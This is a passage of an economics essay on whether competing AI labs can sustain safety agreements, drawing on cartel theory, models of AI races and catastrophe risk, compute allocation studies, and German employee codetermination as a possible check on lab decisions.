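Rotemberg and Saloner tested the idea on a railway cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when it carried the most grain. Low prices could have caused the heavy traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also checked how long ice had closed the Great Lakes to competing ships and how much grain American farmers had produced. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885, and the harvests of 1884 and 1885 were the largest of the period. But the comparison covers only seven years, and the two measures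 sometimes conflict. The lakes were closed for as long in 1883 as in 1884, but there was no price war in 1883, which Rotemberg and Saloner attribute to a smaller harvest. Yet the 1881 harvest was smaller still, and there was a price war that year.

Real booms and slumps usually last longer than one period, so current sales do help predict future sales. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) includes this in its model. The gain from cheating was still greatest in booms, but firms found it hardest to cooperate in recessions, because they then had relatively little profit to lose from a price war. At the same level of demand, prices were lower when demand was falling than when it was rising. In the two-lab example with *m* = 20 this year, the required discount factor is 0.63 if the market is about to grow permanently to 30, and 0.923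 if it is about to shrink permanently to 10.

These two models conflict less than they seem to, because their predictions depend on how long firms expect current conditions to last. Rotemberg and Saloner wrote that if firms knew demand would stay high, fear of losing those future profits might keep them cooperating during a boom. Haltiwanger and Harrington's assumption seems closer to the AI industry, where labs commit to buying computing power years ahead and investors value them on profits expected far in the future. A slump would probably change expectations about later years too.

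*Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse when firms have little capacity, which for AI labs means little computing power. If customers want more than all the firms together can supply, firms still earn good profits after an agreement breaks down, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating. Growing demand can then weaken an agreement. But a lab that is short of chips also gains less from cheating, because it can't serve many of the customers it might take from its rivals.

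*Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, working paper 1982, journal version 1984) studies firms that can't see what their rivals are doing. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if a rival secretly sells more but also if customers buy less. To deter cheating, the firms have to respond to any large fall in price by competing hard for a while, so an unexpected slump in demand can start a price war even if no firm has cheated.

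A careful lab that loses customers in a slump might wrongly suspect its rival of skipping tests and cut its own testing in response. The railway evidence doesn't support the idea that price wars start this way. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, Porter's own study of the cartel found no sign that its breakdowns followed unexpectedly low demand. Still, the labs' problem is harder than the railways', because a rival's testing is harder to observe than the price of shipping grain.

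### Where price-fixing is a poor guide to safety

A permanently smaller market weakens a safety agreement with a fixed bill, *s*, because each lab has to pay the same amount out of a smaller income. If *s* is zero, a smaller market does not weaken the agreement, because the gain from cheating and the later loss shrink in the same proportion. The two-lab example then needs a discount factor of at least 0.625 in a steady market of any size.

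Customers benefit from a price war, but when labs retaliate by cutting tests, customers and everyone else are less safe. A lab that cares about the public might therefore refuse to retaliate, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from cheating. But a catastrophe could also hurt the defector, which adds to its expected loss. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies this shared danger and finds that patience favours pacing there too.

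A threat of endless punishment is also hard to believe. After a defection, both labs in the example would earn more by making peace, so each might expect the other to forgive it. If retaliation were temporary and both labs had a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to last four years to deter defection in the steady market and 15 years in the permanent slump, which few people in AI would take seriously as a threat.

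The theory also assumes that the game continues. A price cartel can last for decades, but rivals can't punish a lab that has already won the race.

### When a lab is close to failing

A company that might fail within a year has less reason to protect next year's profits. Suppose our lab with the 10% required return also has a 20% chance of failing each year. Its discount factor drops from 0.91 to about 0.73, so it now breaks an agreement that requires a discount factor of at least 0.75.

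Airlines offer some evidence that financial weakness makes companies more aggressive. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, studied 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, especially if they had a lot of debt. Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, measured quality by lost baggage and late flights and found that it fell when airlines were in financial distress. Lower quality is a closer parallel to reduced safety spending than a price war is, although passengers notice lost baggage much sooner than a lab's customers would notice that a safety test was missing.

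Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feedback and Contagion through Distressed Competition* that distressed firms compete harder, which cuts profit margins and pushes both them and their rivals further into distress. In the two-lab example, one lab's troubles would reduce *m* for both, so a healthy lab would also lose some of its reason to cooperate.

A lab with plenty of cash needs watching as well as the weakest one, because it might see a rival's crisis as a chance to win the market permanently. Rotemberg and Saloner mention in a footnote that when firms find it difficult to borrow, a recession may be the ideal time for large companies to push out smaller ones.

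### How quickly labs find out, and how many take part

The example assumes that labs discover a defection within a year. If discovery takes two years, the defector collects its gain twice before retaliation begins, and the discount factor needed in the steady market rises from 0.75 to 0.87. If discovery takes three months, the discount factor needed falls to 0.32.

| Time to discover a defection | δ needed, steady market | δ needed, permanent slump |
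|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| One year | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Two years | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In this example, quick detection more than makes up for a permanent halving of the market. An agreement that labs check every quarter is easier to keep in the slump than one they check every year in good times. But AI develops quickly, and three months of undetected cheating could bring a larger lead than the example assumes.

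Frequent renewal might also help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about agreements between countries to restrain AI, suggests that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier because each side has more future dealings to protect. This is a conjecture, because the paper's model doesn't include repeated renewals.

Some evidence suggests that people retaliate as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, which works much like a discount factor of 0.8. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback.

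Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who started with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The researchers had planned the comparison of risk levels in advance but not the analysis of retaliation, so the retaliation finding is more tentative. If labs behave similarly, warnings about risk may do less to preserve an agreement than starting with safe choices and avoiding false alarms about rivals' conduct.

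More members make an agreement harder to keep. In Rotemberg and Saloner's pricing model, a firm that cheats takes the whole market instead of an equal share. With steady demand, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The figures for labs would differ because a careless lab wouldn't win every customer, but each extra member still adds business that a defector could take. In Gan's model of racing labs, total risk also rises in the calibrated cases as labs join, even though each may put a smaller share of its computing into research.

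A lab could agree to change its payoffs, for instance by swapping some profits with its rival or posting a bond that it loses if it cheats. In the last good year before the permanent slump, a $2 billion bond would reduce the gain from cheating from $12 billion to $10 billion, just enough to deter the company with a 10% return.

### Does expensive computing make labs safer?

Labs buy computing power both to make their models safer and to make them stronger, so a higher price could reduce either safety or danger. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competing labs that divide the computing power they buy between performance, which improves their chance of winning a prize, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster.

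The result depends on three quantities. A 1% increase in the computing a lab uses for safety improves its safety by α%. A 1% increase in the computing it uses for performance improves performance by β%. Each 1% of extra performance reduces safety by θ%, because a stronger model is harder to make safe. If a lab buys 1% more computing for each purpose, safety improves by α% directly but worsens by θβ% because the model is stronger. For identical labs, a higher price of computing makes a disaster less likely only when θβ > α, or equivalently θ > α/β.

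Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, a lab that doubles all its computing reduces its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%, so a higher price helps by discouraging the purchase. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by about 19%, so a higher price does harm.

The result also applies to falling returns, because in this model halving both the prize and the labs' losses from a disaster has the same effect on their choices as doubling the price of computing. So a slump could make labs safer, but only if performance makes safety difficult enough. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real systems, so we can't use the model to predict whether a slump would make labs more or less safe.

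They also examined discounts for a single lab, such as a cloud partner might offer. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured lab no longer has serious competition and can take more care. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely. When stronger models are much harder to make safe, helping a weaker lab catch up intensifies the race, even if the help is well meant.

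Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer over a range of values but did not prove them in general. Their model covers neither retaliation nor bankruptcy, because its labs make their choices once and can't leave the market.

### Who should give up computing power for safety?

A lab with a fixed amount of computing power can take what it needs for safety from customers or from research that makes its models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options. Taking it from customers reduces the service they get now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the day when that research is finished and its computing power can go to customers, but it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives.

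Gan's main scenario starts with 50% of computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Its 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on that group's judgments and are not estimates of the real danger. Customers can lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18-month scenario. If they give up enough computing to raise safety's share steadily to 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. Using more of the safety computing early reduces it to 51% with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come.

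Whether computing for safety should come from customers alone or partly from research depends on how much computing customers could use once the research is finished. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, finishing the research later would be a large loss, so the computing should come from customers. Below 63.5%, some should come from research too. The case for taking some from research gets stronger as society wants more safety computing, because customers lose more from each further cut when they have already given up a lot.

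The answer also changes if a lab already spends more than about 64% of its computing budget on research. It then loses less by cutting research than by cutting service, however much customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should slow research before it cuts service, although the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

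A lab that is short of cash would welcome part of this advice, because it could do safety work without turning away paying customers. But the lab would also have to slow its research, which it would be reluctant to do alone while racing rivals. Gan's model has one lab under a regulator that can see and enforce how the lab divides its computing, and it represents rivals only by a limit on delay. Competing labs would need an agreement that meets the repeated-game condition, or something stronger.

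Falling demand could make the computing part of that agreement cheaper. Anthropic buys most of its computing under multi-year commitments, so if customers left, some of what it had already paid for would sit idle. Moving that computing into safety research would cost little extra. In the two-lab example, *s* would fall without any cut in safety work, much as American mines lost less by stopping for safety when metal prices were low. The saving wouldn't extend to salaries or delayed releases, and it would disappear if the lab could rent its spare computing to someone else.

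## Does a shared risk of catastrophe make rivals slow down together?

The repeated-game condition depends on fear of a rival's retaliation. Labs also have reason to fear a catastrophe, since one that ended the industry would ruin careful and careless labs alike. This shared danger might persuade them to slow down, but a lab that expects its rivals to press on anyway may decide it might as well be first.

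*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of this problem, in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

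If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Suppose μ is 1. Two teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) choose *s* = 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. But two teams with *e* = 0.5 take every precaution (*s* = 1), because winning isn't worth the extra danger to them.

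In this model, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with *e* = 1 know their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a limited argument against transparency between labs, because the teams choose their safety level only once. They can therefore use information to compete, but not to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

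### When two labs would pace out of self-interest

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two rival firms that respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause up to one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while neither is above the threshold. If either goes above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The yearly rate of this risk is called the hazard.

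A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns a profit of exp(α*A* − β*B*). The values used here are invented, with α at 0.10, β at 0.04 and *g* at 0.5. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 4%. If both firms race at full speed, each firm's profit grows by about 6% a year. If both pace, keeping exactly to the safety threshold, it grows by about 3% a year.

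Each firm therefore gives up 3% of growth a year by pacing, and both are better off pacing if racing carries a hazard above 3% a year, the paper's lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β). The hazard may grow as firms move further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. A second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is 5% here.

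| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 3% a year | Racing only |
| 3% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle range, firms face a dilemma like the one in the payoff table for careful and careless labs. Suppose the hazard is 4% whenever a firm is above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at 8% a year. This table shows the value of a firm's future profits for each $1 it now earns in a year, if neither firm ever changes speed.

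| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | $20.00 | $9.09 |
| Firm races | $25.00 | $16.67 |

A firm gets $25 if it races while its rival paces, compared with $20 if both pace. But a rival that sees this happening will race too, and then each firm gets only $16.67. Once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. This makes the threat to race believable, but it also means that two firms that start out racing can get stuck there. A public agreement could help even if nobody can enforce it, by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to slow down.

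Above 5%, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so always racing can't be a stable policy. The firm gives up 5% of growth a year by slowing down, but there is no danger until the rival catches up and passes the threshold.

When the risk of catastrophe is below 3% a year, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to slow down isn't worth keeping for either. But a risk of 2% a year adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over 20 years. The firms accept that chance because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down together would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else. A government that represents the public might therefore want the firms to slow down even when none of them wants to.

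Firms can also race for so long that they no longer want to pause. A pause doesn't remove the danger from models already above the threshold, so firms that pause have to wait for safety to catch up while their profits stay flat. With a 4% hazard and an 8% discount rate, two equally capable firms will wait if safety is less than about 2.8 years behind, but both prefer to keep racing if it is further behind.

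### When labs can't see each other's latest models

A lab's rivals may not learn about a new model until it goes on sale. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still believes the firm is going slowly. The firm keeps the lead it gains even after the rival starts racing too.

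The longest lag at which firms can keep pacing depends heavily on the hazard. For two firms with an 8% discount rate, the limit is about 12.8 years at a hazard of 4% and about one year at 3.1%, just above the lower cutoff. At 5% or more, they can keep pacing with any lag, because a firm gains nothing by racing even against a rival that never responds. But when there is a lag, two firms that expect each other to race can still get stuck racing at any level of hazard.

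The twelve-year limit comes from an example in which a year of racing against a pacing rival raises profits by only about 8%. If growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as fast, the limit would be 1.3 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the lag by reporting capabilities before deployment, but this would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators found.

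The lag may also matter more as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock*, which is about countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies. A country that cheats later in the pause can therefore advance faster, so the others have less time to respond and need closer monitoring to deter it. The same would apply to labs that keep installing chips while they hold back their research.

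Trust is a separate problem from visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop developing but never restart. In their model, only further development is dangerous, so stopping removes the danger at once, and firms can keep selling their existing products. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that suspect their rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.

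Faster detection doesn't always help in this earlier model. When trust is moderate, a small improvement can lead each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. A larger improvement solves this problem, because a firm that stops can count on the other to respond quickly. Annual monitoring reports could therefore be too infrequent for labs that would cooperate if the reports were weekly.

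### What a fall in returns would change

Neither of these papers studies a slump, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that halving all profits would leave the firms' choices unchanged, because every value in the dollar table would halve too. In the earlier two-lab example, a permanent slump weakened an agreement because the labs had a fixed safety bill to pay. Here the only cost of safety is delayed profit, so that cost falls when profits fall.

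Other kinds of slump move the cutoffs.

| Change | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3% | 5% |
| All profits halve | 3% | 5% |
| Own capability adds less to profit (α falls to 0.08) | 2% | 4% |
| Rival's capability takes away more profit (β rises to 0.06) | 2% | 5% |
| Safety advances more slowly (*g* falls to 0.3) | 4.2% | 7% |

If customers stop paying much more for a stronger model, α falls and pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. When β is higher, rivals take more business from each other, so they gain less by racing together and therefore give up less by pacing together.

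The last row matters most for safety spending. Safety progress is free and automatic in the paper, but a real lab has to pay for it. If a slump led labs to cut safety research and *g* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, firms facing a 4% hazard could no longer sustain pacing, although the fall in profits alone would not have caused this.

A slump could also make labs less patient if investors demanded higher returns. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs, but it does affect how long a lag pacing can survive. In the example with a 4% hazard, raising the rate from 8% to 10% reduces that lag from 12.8 years to 9.3. If the hazard grows during a race, impatience also affects the cutoffs, because much of the danger comes in later years, which an impatient firm cares less about. For a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily, firms with a discount rate of 8% can sustain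 pacing if each year of racing adds at least 0.21 percentage points to the hazard. At a rate of 15%, each year has to add at least 0.43 points.

So the model gives no general reason to expect labs to abandon pacing when returns fall. Their response depends on whether the slump reduces the reward for capability or leaves labs impatient and short of money for safety research.

### Three labs racing for a prize

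Gan is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the scenario where three labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule, each lab chooses once what share of its computing to put into capability research, and always puts 5% into safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab has a business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as a single business.

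Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three were level.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole period, before labs accept it. Under a common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.0025 to make up for receiving profits a month later. A lab choosing alone bears only a third of the danger that its own research adds, which raises the requirement to 0.0075. Delaying would also put it behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 0.075. The racing lab therefore rejects a month's delay unless it reduces cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

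| Arrangement | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and it is hard to imagine labs agreeing to it. The last row is a more realistic guide to what they might accept, but it leaves a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

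One lab slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again.

By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits might still reduce the danger by leading labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety's share of computing from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further, but the labs would respond to the extra safety by racing faster,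 putting 75% of their computing into research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the chance down to 4.1%.

Gan's calculations suggest that a slump's effect depends on whether it lowers the value of the prize or of the labs' ordinary business. If both lose the same proportion of their value, the labs' choices don't change. If the prize loses two-thirds of its value and the businesses lose nothing, racing labs reduce research to about 8% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. But if the businesses lose two-thirds of their value and the prize loses nothing, the prize matters more to each lab, so they put 95% of computing, the most they can, into research, and the chance rises to 81%. A lab would be in that position if its customers were leaving but its investors still expected one company to dominate the industry.

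### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the calibration as an illustration. The 75% chance and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research. He then set how much a head start improves a lab's chances so that labs in the model would choose to do so. The calculation therefore shows how much a head start would have to improve those chances to explain racing at that speed, given the other assumptions. It can't show that real labs race because of a prize.

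The prize's estimated importance also depends on which change the calculation makes first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in danger between racing and a common rule. Removing it after making each lab count all the danger from its own research closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

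For some inputs the calibration has no solution. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes labs choose a research share of 50%. In either case, delay makes labs so little safer that they would put more than half their computing into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5% to 10%, below the 11.8% threshold. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher because it applies only if AI advances rapidly. Readers who accept the survey figures can't use the 18-month scenario as it stands, but they have no reason to expect slower labs.

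Restraint looks better than racing across the cases Gan tests, and one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. These conclusions deserve more confidence than the exact figures of 69 months and 5.8%.

### Why the two models disagree

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* and Gan's model differ mainly in whether a lab can react to its rivals. In the first, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same, so it may gain nothing from cheating. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so no lab can punish another for speeding up. His finding that a voluntary promise would fail largely follows from this assumption. Real labs can change course when a rival releases a stronger model, but they may not see what it is building internally. The longer that work stays hidden, the more closely their situation resembles Gan's model.

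The accord's audits could help sustain pacing, even without a limit on speed, if labs promptly learned from them what their rivals had built. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, as Gan notes, so it may do little to help labs find out sooner.

The models also differ in which labs create the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the most capable firm, so a leader that slows down can remove the danger for a while by itself. In Gan's model, each of the three labs creates a third of the danger, so two thirds remain if one lab stops. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits a danger that appears only at the frontier, such as a new ability to escape human control. Gan's fits better if any of several labs could have a serious accident.

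A third difference is that Gan's race ends, with one lab winning a prize that nobody can take back. The two firms in the other model keep earning profits indefinitely, so each always has future profits to protect. Labs that expect a decisive winner within a few years will find it harder to cooperate than labs that expect to compete for decades, even if both groups estimate the danger correctly.

Neither model limits the money available for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the danger increases. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether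 it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market. A shortage of money would therefore delay AGI in their model but not necessarily make it safer.

They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they know about the shared danger and expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

### Sharing knowledge with a lab that is behind

If labs hurry because they are racing for the lead, one remedy is to make a lead harder to gain. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances all of them equally, so each has to weigh all the danger it adds. The labs slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule. Real labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

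Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a model of technology races between countries, describes a more selective bargain in which the leader shares some of its AI discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't divert it to weapons.

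When the reward for winning is high, a shared risk of catastrophe makes two rivals slow down together only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer it anything.

Sharing discoveries with a weaker rival may work where paying it to stop frontier research would fail. Suppose a leading lab promises the rival $1 billion a year to stop. The rival falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer fears it and can stop paying. A rival that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing discoveries instead keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that a sharing deal doesn't need perfect monitoring by either side.

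This is compatible with the finding of Jensen and colleagues that helping a weaker lab catch up can intensify a race. In their model, the weaker lab gets cheap computing with no conditions and can use it to compete. Under this bargain, the help stops if the weaker lab starts racing. The bargain could also suit a leader that is short of cash, because the leader gives the weaker lab discoveries it has already made instead of money.

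## Can employees share control of an AI lab?

An AI lab has thousands of employees, and some of them learn about a new model's dangers before the directors do. If employees had a formal say, a lab might slow down even when its managers wanted to press on. Models of racing labs exclude this possibility because they treat each lab as a single decision-maker. The best evidence on employee power comes from Germany, where employees of large companies have held half the seats on one of their company's two boards for 50 years.

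### How German codetermination works

The executive board of a German company runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) explains that many company charters also require the supervisory board to approve large investments. Employees sit on the supervisory board. They elect a third of its members in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, and half in larger companies.

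On a 12-seat board, four employee directors need the support of three shareholder directors to win a vote, while six need only one. But if the shareholder directors vote together, employees lose even with half the seats. Suppose a lab's charter required the supervisory board to approve major releases, and the board split 6–6 on one, with all the employee directors against it. Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), the board would vote again, and if that vote also tied, the chair would get an extra vote. Choosing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, but if the board can't reach one, the shareholder directors choose alone. One of the employee seats also goes to a senior manager, who may side with the shareholders.

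The same Act lets employee directors delay the appointment or dismissal of a chief executive, but not prevent it. The first vote needs a two-thirds majority. If it fails, a four-person committee with two from each side has a month to propose a solution. After that a simple majority is enough, and the chair can again break a tie.

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, complains that shareholders increasingly use the chair's extra vote instead of seeking agreement, and wants to abolish it. In coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, a neutral member already breaks ties instead, according to IG Metall's *Laws on employee co-determination in German companies* (2018). The Allies imposed this stronger version of co-determination after the Second World War to restrain heavy industry, which had helped finance the Nazis and had supplied both world wars, EPI explains. Researchers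 have little good evidence on the effects of this stronger version.

The 1976 Act covers only companies with certain German legal forms, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. It also exempts companies that directly and mainly pursue scientific or charitable aims. A German lab with a public mission might try to claim that exemption, but this would be hard if it earned billions from customers. In the US, Democratic senators proposed laws in 2018 that would have given employees of large companies 33–40% of board seats.

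### What works councils can block

German employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff. The council's powers under the Works Constitution Act depend on the subject (Federal Ministry of Justice, English translation).

| Decision | Power of the works council |
|---|---|
| Overtime and bonus rates | Employer needs its agreement |
| Software that monitors staff | Employer needs its agreement |
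| Using AI in the company's own work | Employer must inform and consult it |
| Dismissing an employee | Employer must give it the reasons first, or the dismissal is void |
| Dismissing a council member without notice | Employer needs its consent or a court's |
| Releasing a product | None |

If the two sides can't agree on overtime, bonuses or monitoring, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and an independent chair votes only if the others tie.

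A lab's works council could use these powers to slow development indirectly. It could refuse compulsory overtime before a launch, or oppose a bonus for finishing a model by a certain date. But the conciliation committee has to consider the interests of the business and its employees, not those of the public. The council's powers over health and safety cover accidents at work, so they wouldn't apply to a model that endangered people elsewhere. The council also can't call a strike or reveal trade secrets that the employer has declared confidential.

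### What happened to wages, investment and jobs

Critics of codetermination have long predicted that employee directors would push up wages and discourage investment. Jäger and colleagues tested this prediction using a German reform. Before August 1994, most stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats, however small the company. The reform dropped this rule for new corporations with up to 500 employees, while older ones had to keep it. The researchers compared companies founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after.

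Companies with employee directors paid 0.4–2.3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They also produced 2–8% more per worker and had more buildings and equipment. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, put the difference in long-term capital at 40–50%. In the revised paper, the researchers concluded more cautiously that employee seats raised investment "if anything". These findings are reassuring for shareholders, but an AI lab that invested more might build more data centres and develop stronger models sooner.

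Evidence from the Nordic countries also suggests small effects. *Voice at Work* examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a voice on the boards of companies with at least 150 staff. The law didn't change how many people quit, and it slightly improved productivity and companies' chances of survival. Interviews suggested that the new representatives mostly helped information flow. According to EPI, fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives said they influenced strategic decisions. Swedish representatives were almost silent when boards discussed strategy, but more than 90% of Swedish directors thought they had a large influence on working conditions.

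The study most relevant to falling returns, *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018), found a bigger effect. It followed the workplaces of 142 listed German companies between 1990 and 2008. When other companies in the same industry cut employment by at least 5% and didn't recover the next year, companies whose employees held half the board seats kept about 8% more of their staff than companies where employees held a third or none. Skilled and white-collar workers earned about 3.3% less in exchange for this security.

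Most of the companies in the comparison group already had one-third representation, so the result suggests that moving from a third to a half matters, even though the chair can still outvote the employees. Unskilled workers, however, lost their jobs in shocks as they would have elsewhere, and Kim and colleagues found no unskilled workers among the employee directors. They also capped the length of a shock at four years, because they expected any company to cut jobs eventually in a long enough slump.

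These studies measured wages, jobs, investment and similar outcomes, not whether employees stopped or delayed a dangerous product. The German job study suggests that employee directors can make a company keep a costly promise in a downturn, and a promise to maintain safety spending would be one. But the directors protected the groups they came from, and the public, which would suffer most from a dangerous model, elects none of them. Saving jobs could even compete with safety. During shocks, profits fell more at companies where employee directors held half the board seats than at others, so a lab with such a board might keep its researchers but have less money for the computing they need to test models.

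Employees can also agree to share the cost of a slump. According to EPI, German works councils have responded to recessions by negotiating pacts that cut pay or hours instead of jobs. One explanation is that representatives who can see the company's accounts can tell whether the cuts are necessary. The same access could help employees at an AI lab judge a claim that the lab can no longer afford its safety team.

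### Proposals for giving AI workers a say

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), sociologist Isabelle Ferreras argues that AI companies need more employee power than German law provides. AI changes quickly, and the companies know much more about it than regulators do, so outside rules tend to be late or badly aimed. Employees have the knowledge regulators lack, but whistleblower protection only lets them report a danger, not vote on what to do about it.

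Ferreras would add a second board, elected by employees, to the one elected by shareholders, like the two houses of Britain's Parliament. The two boards would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. No chair could break a deadlock in the shareholders' favour, as one can in Germany. Ferreras regards this as a smaller change than turning labs into worker cooperatives.

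Her argument is more convincing about what employees know than about what they want. Employees may understand the danger better than anyone else and still prefer to release the model. Giving each side a veto would also not slow development if both wanted to go faster.

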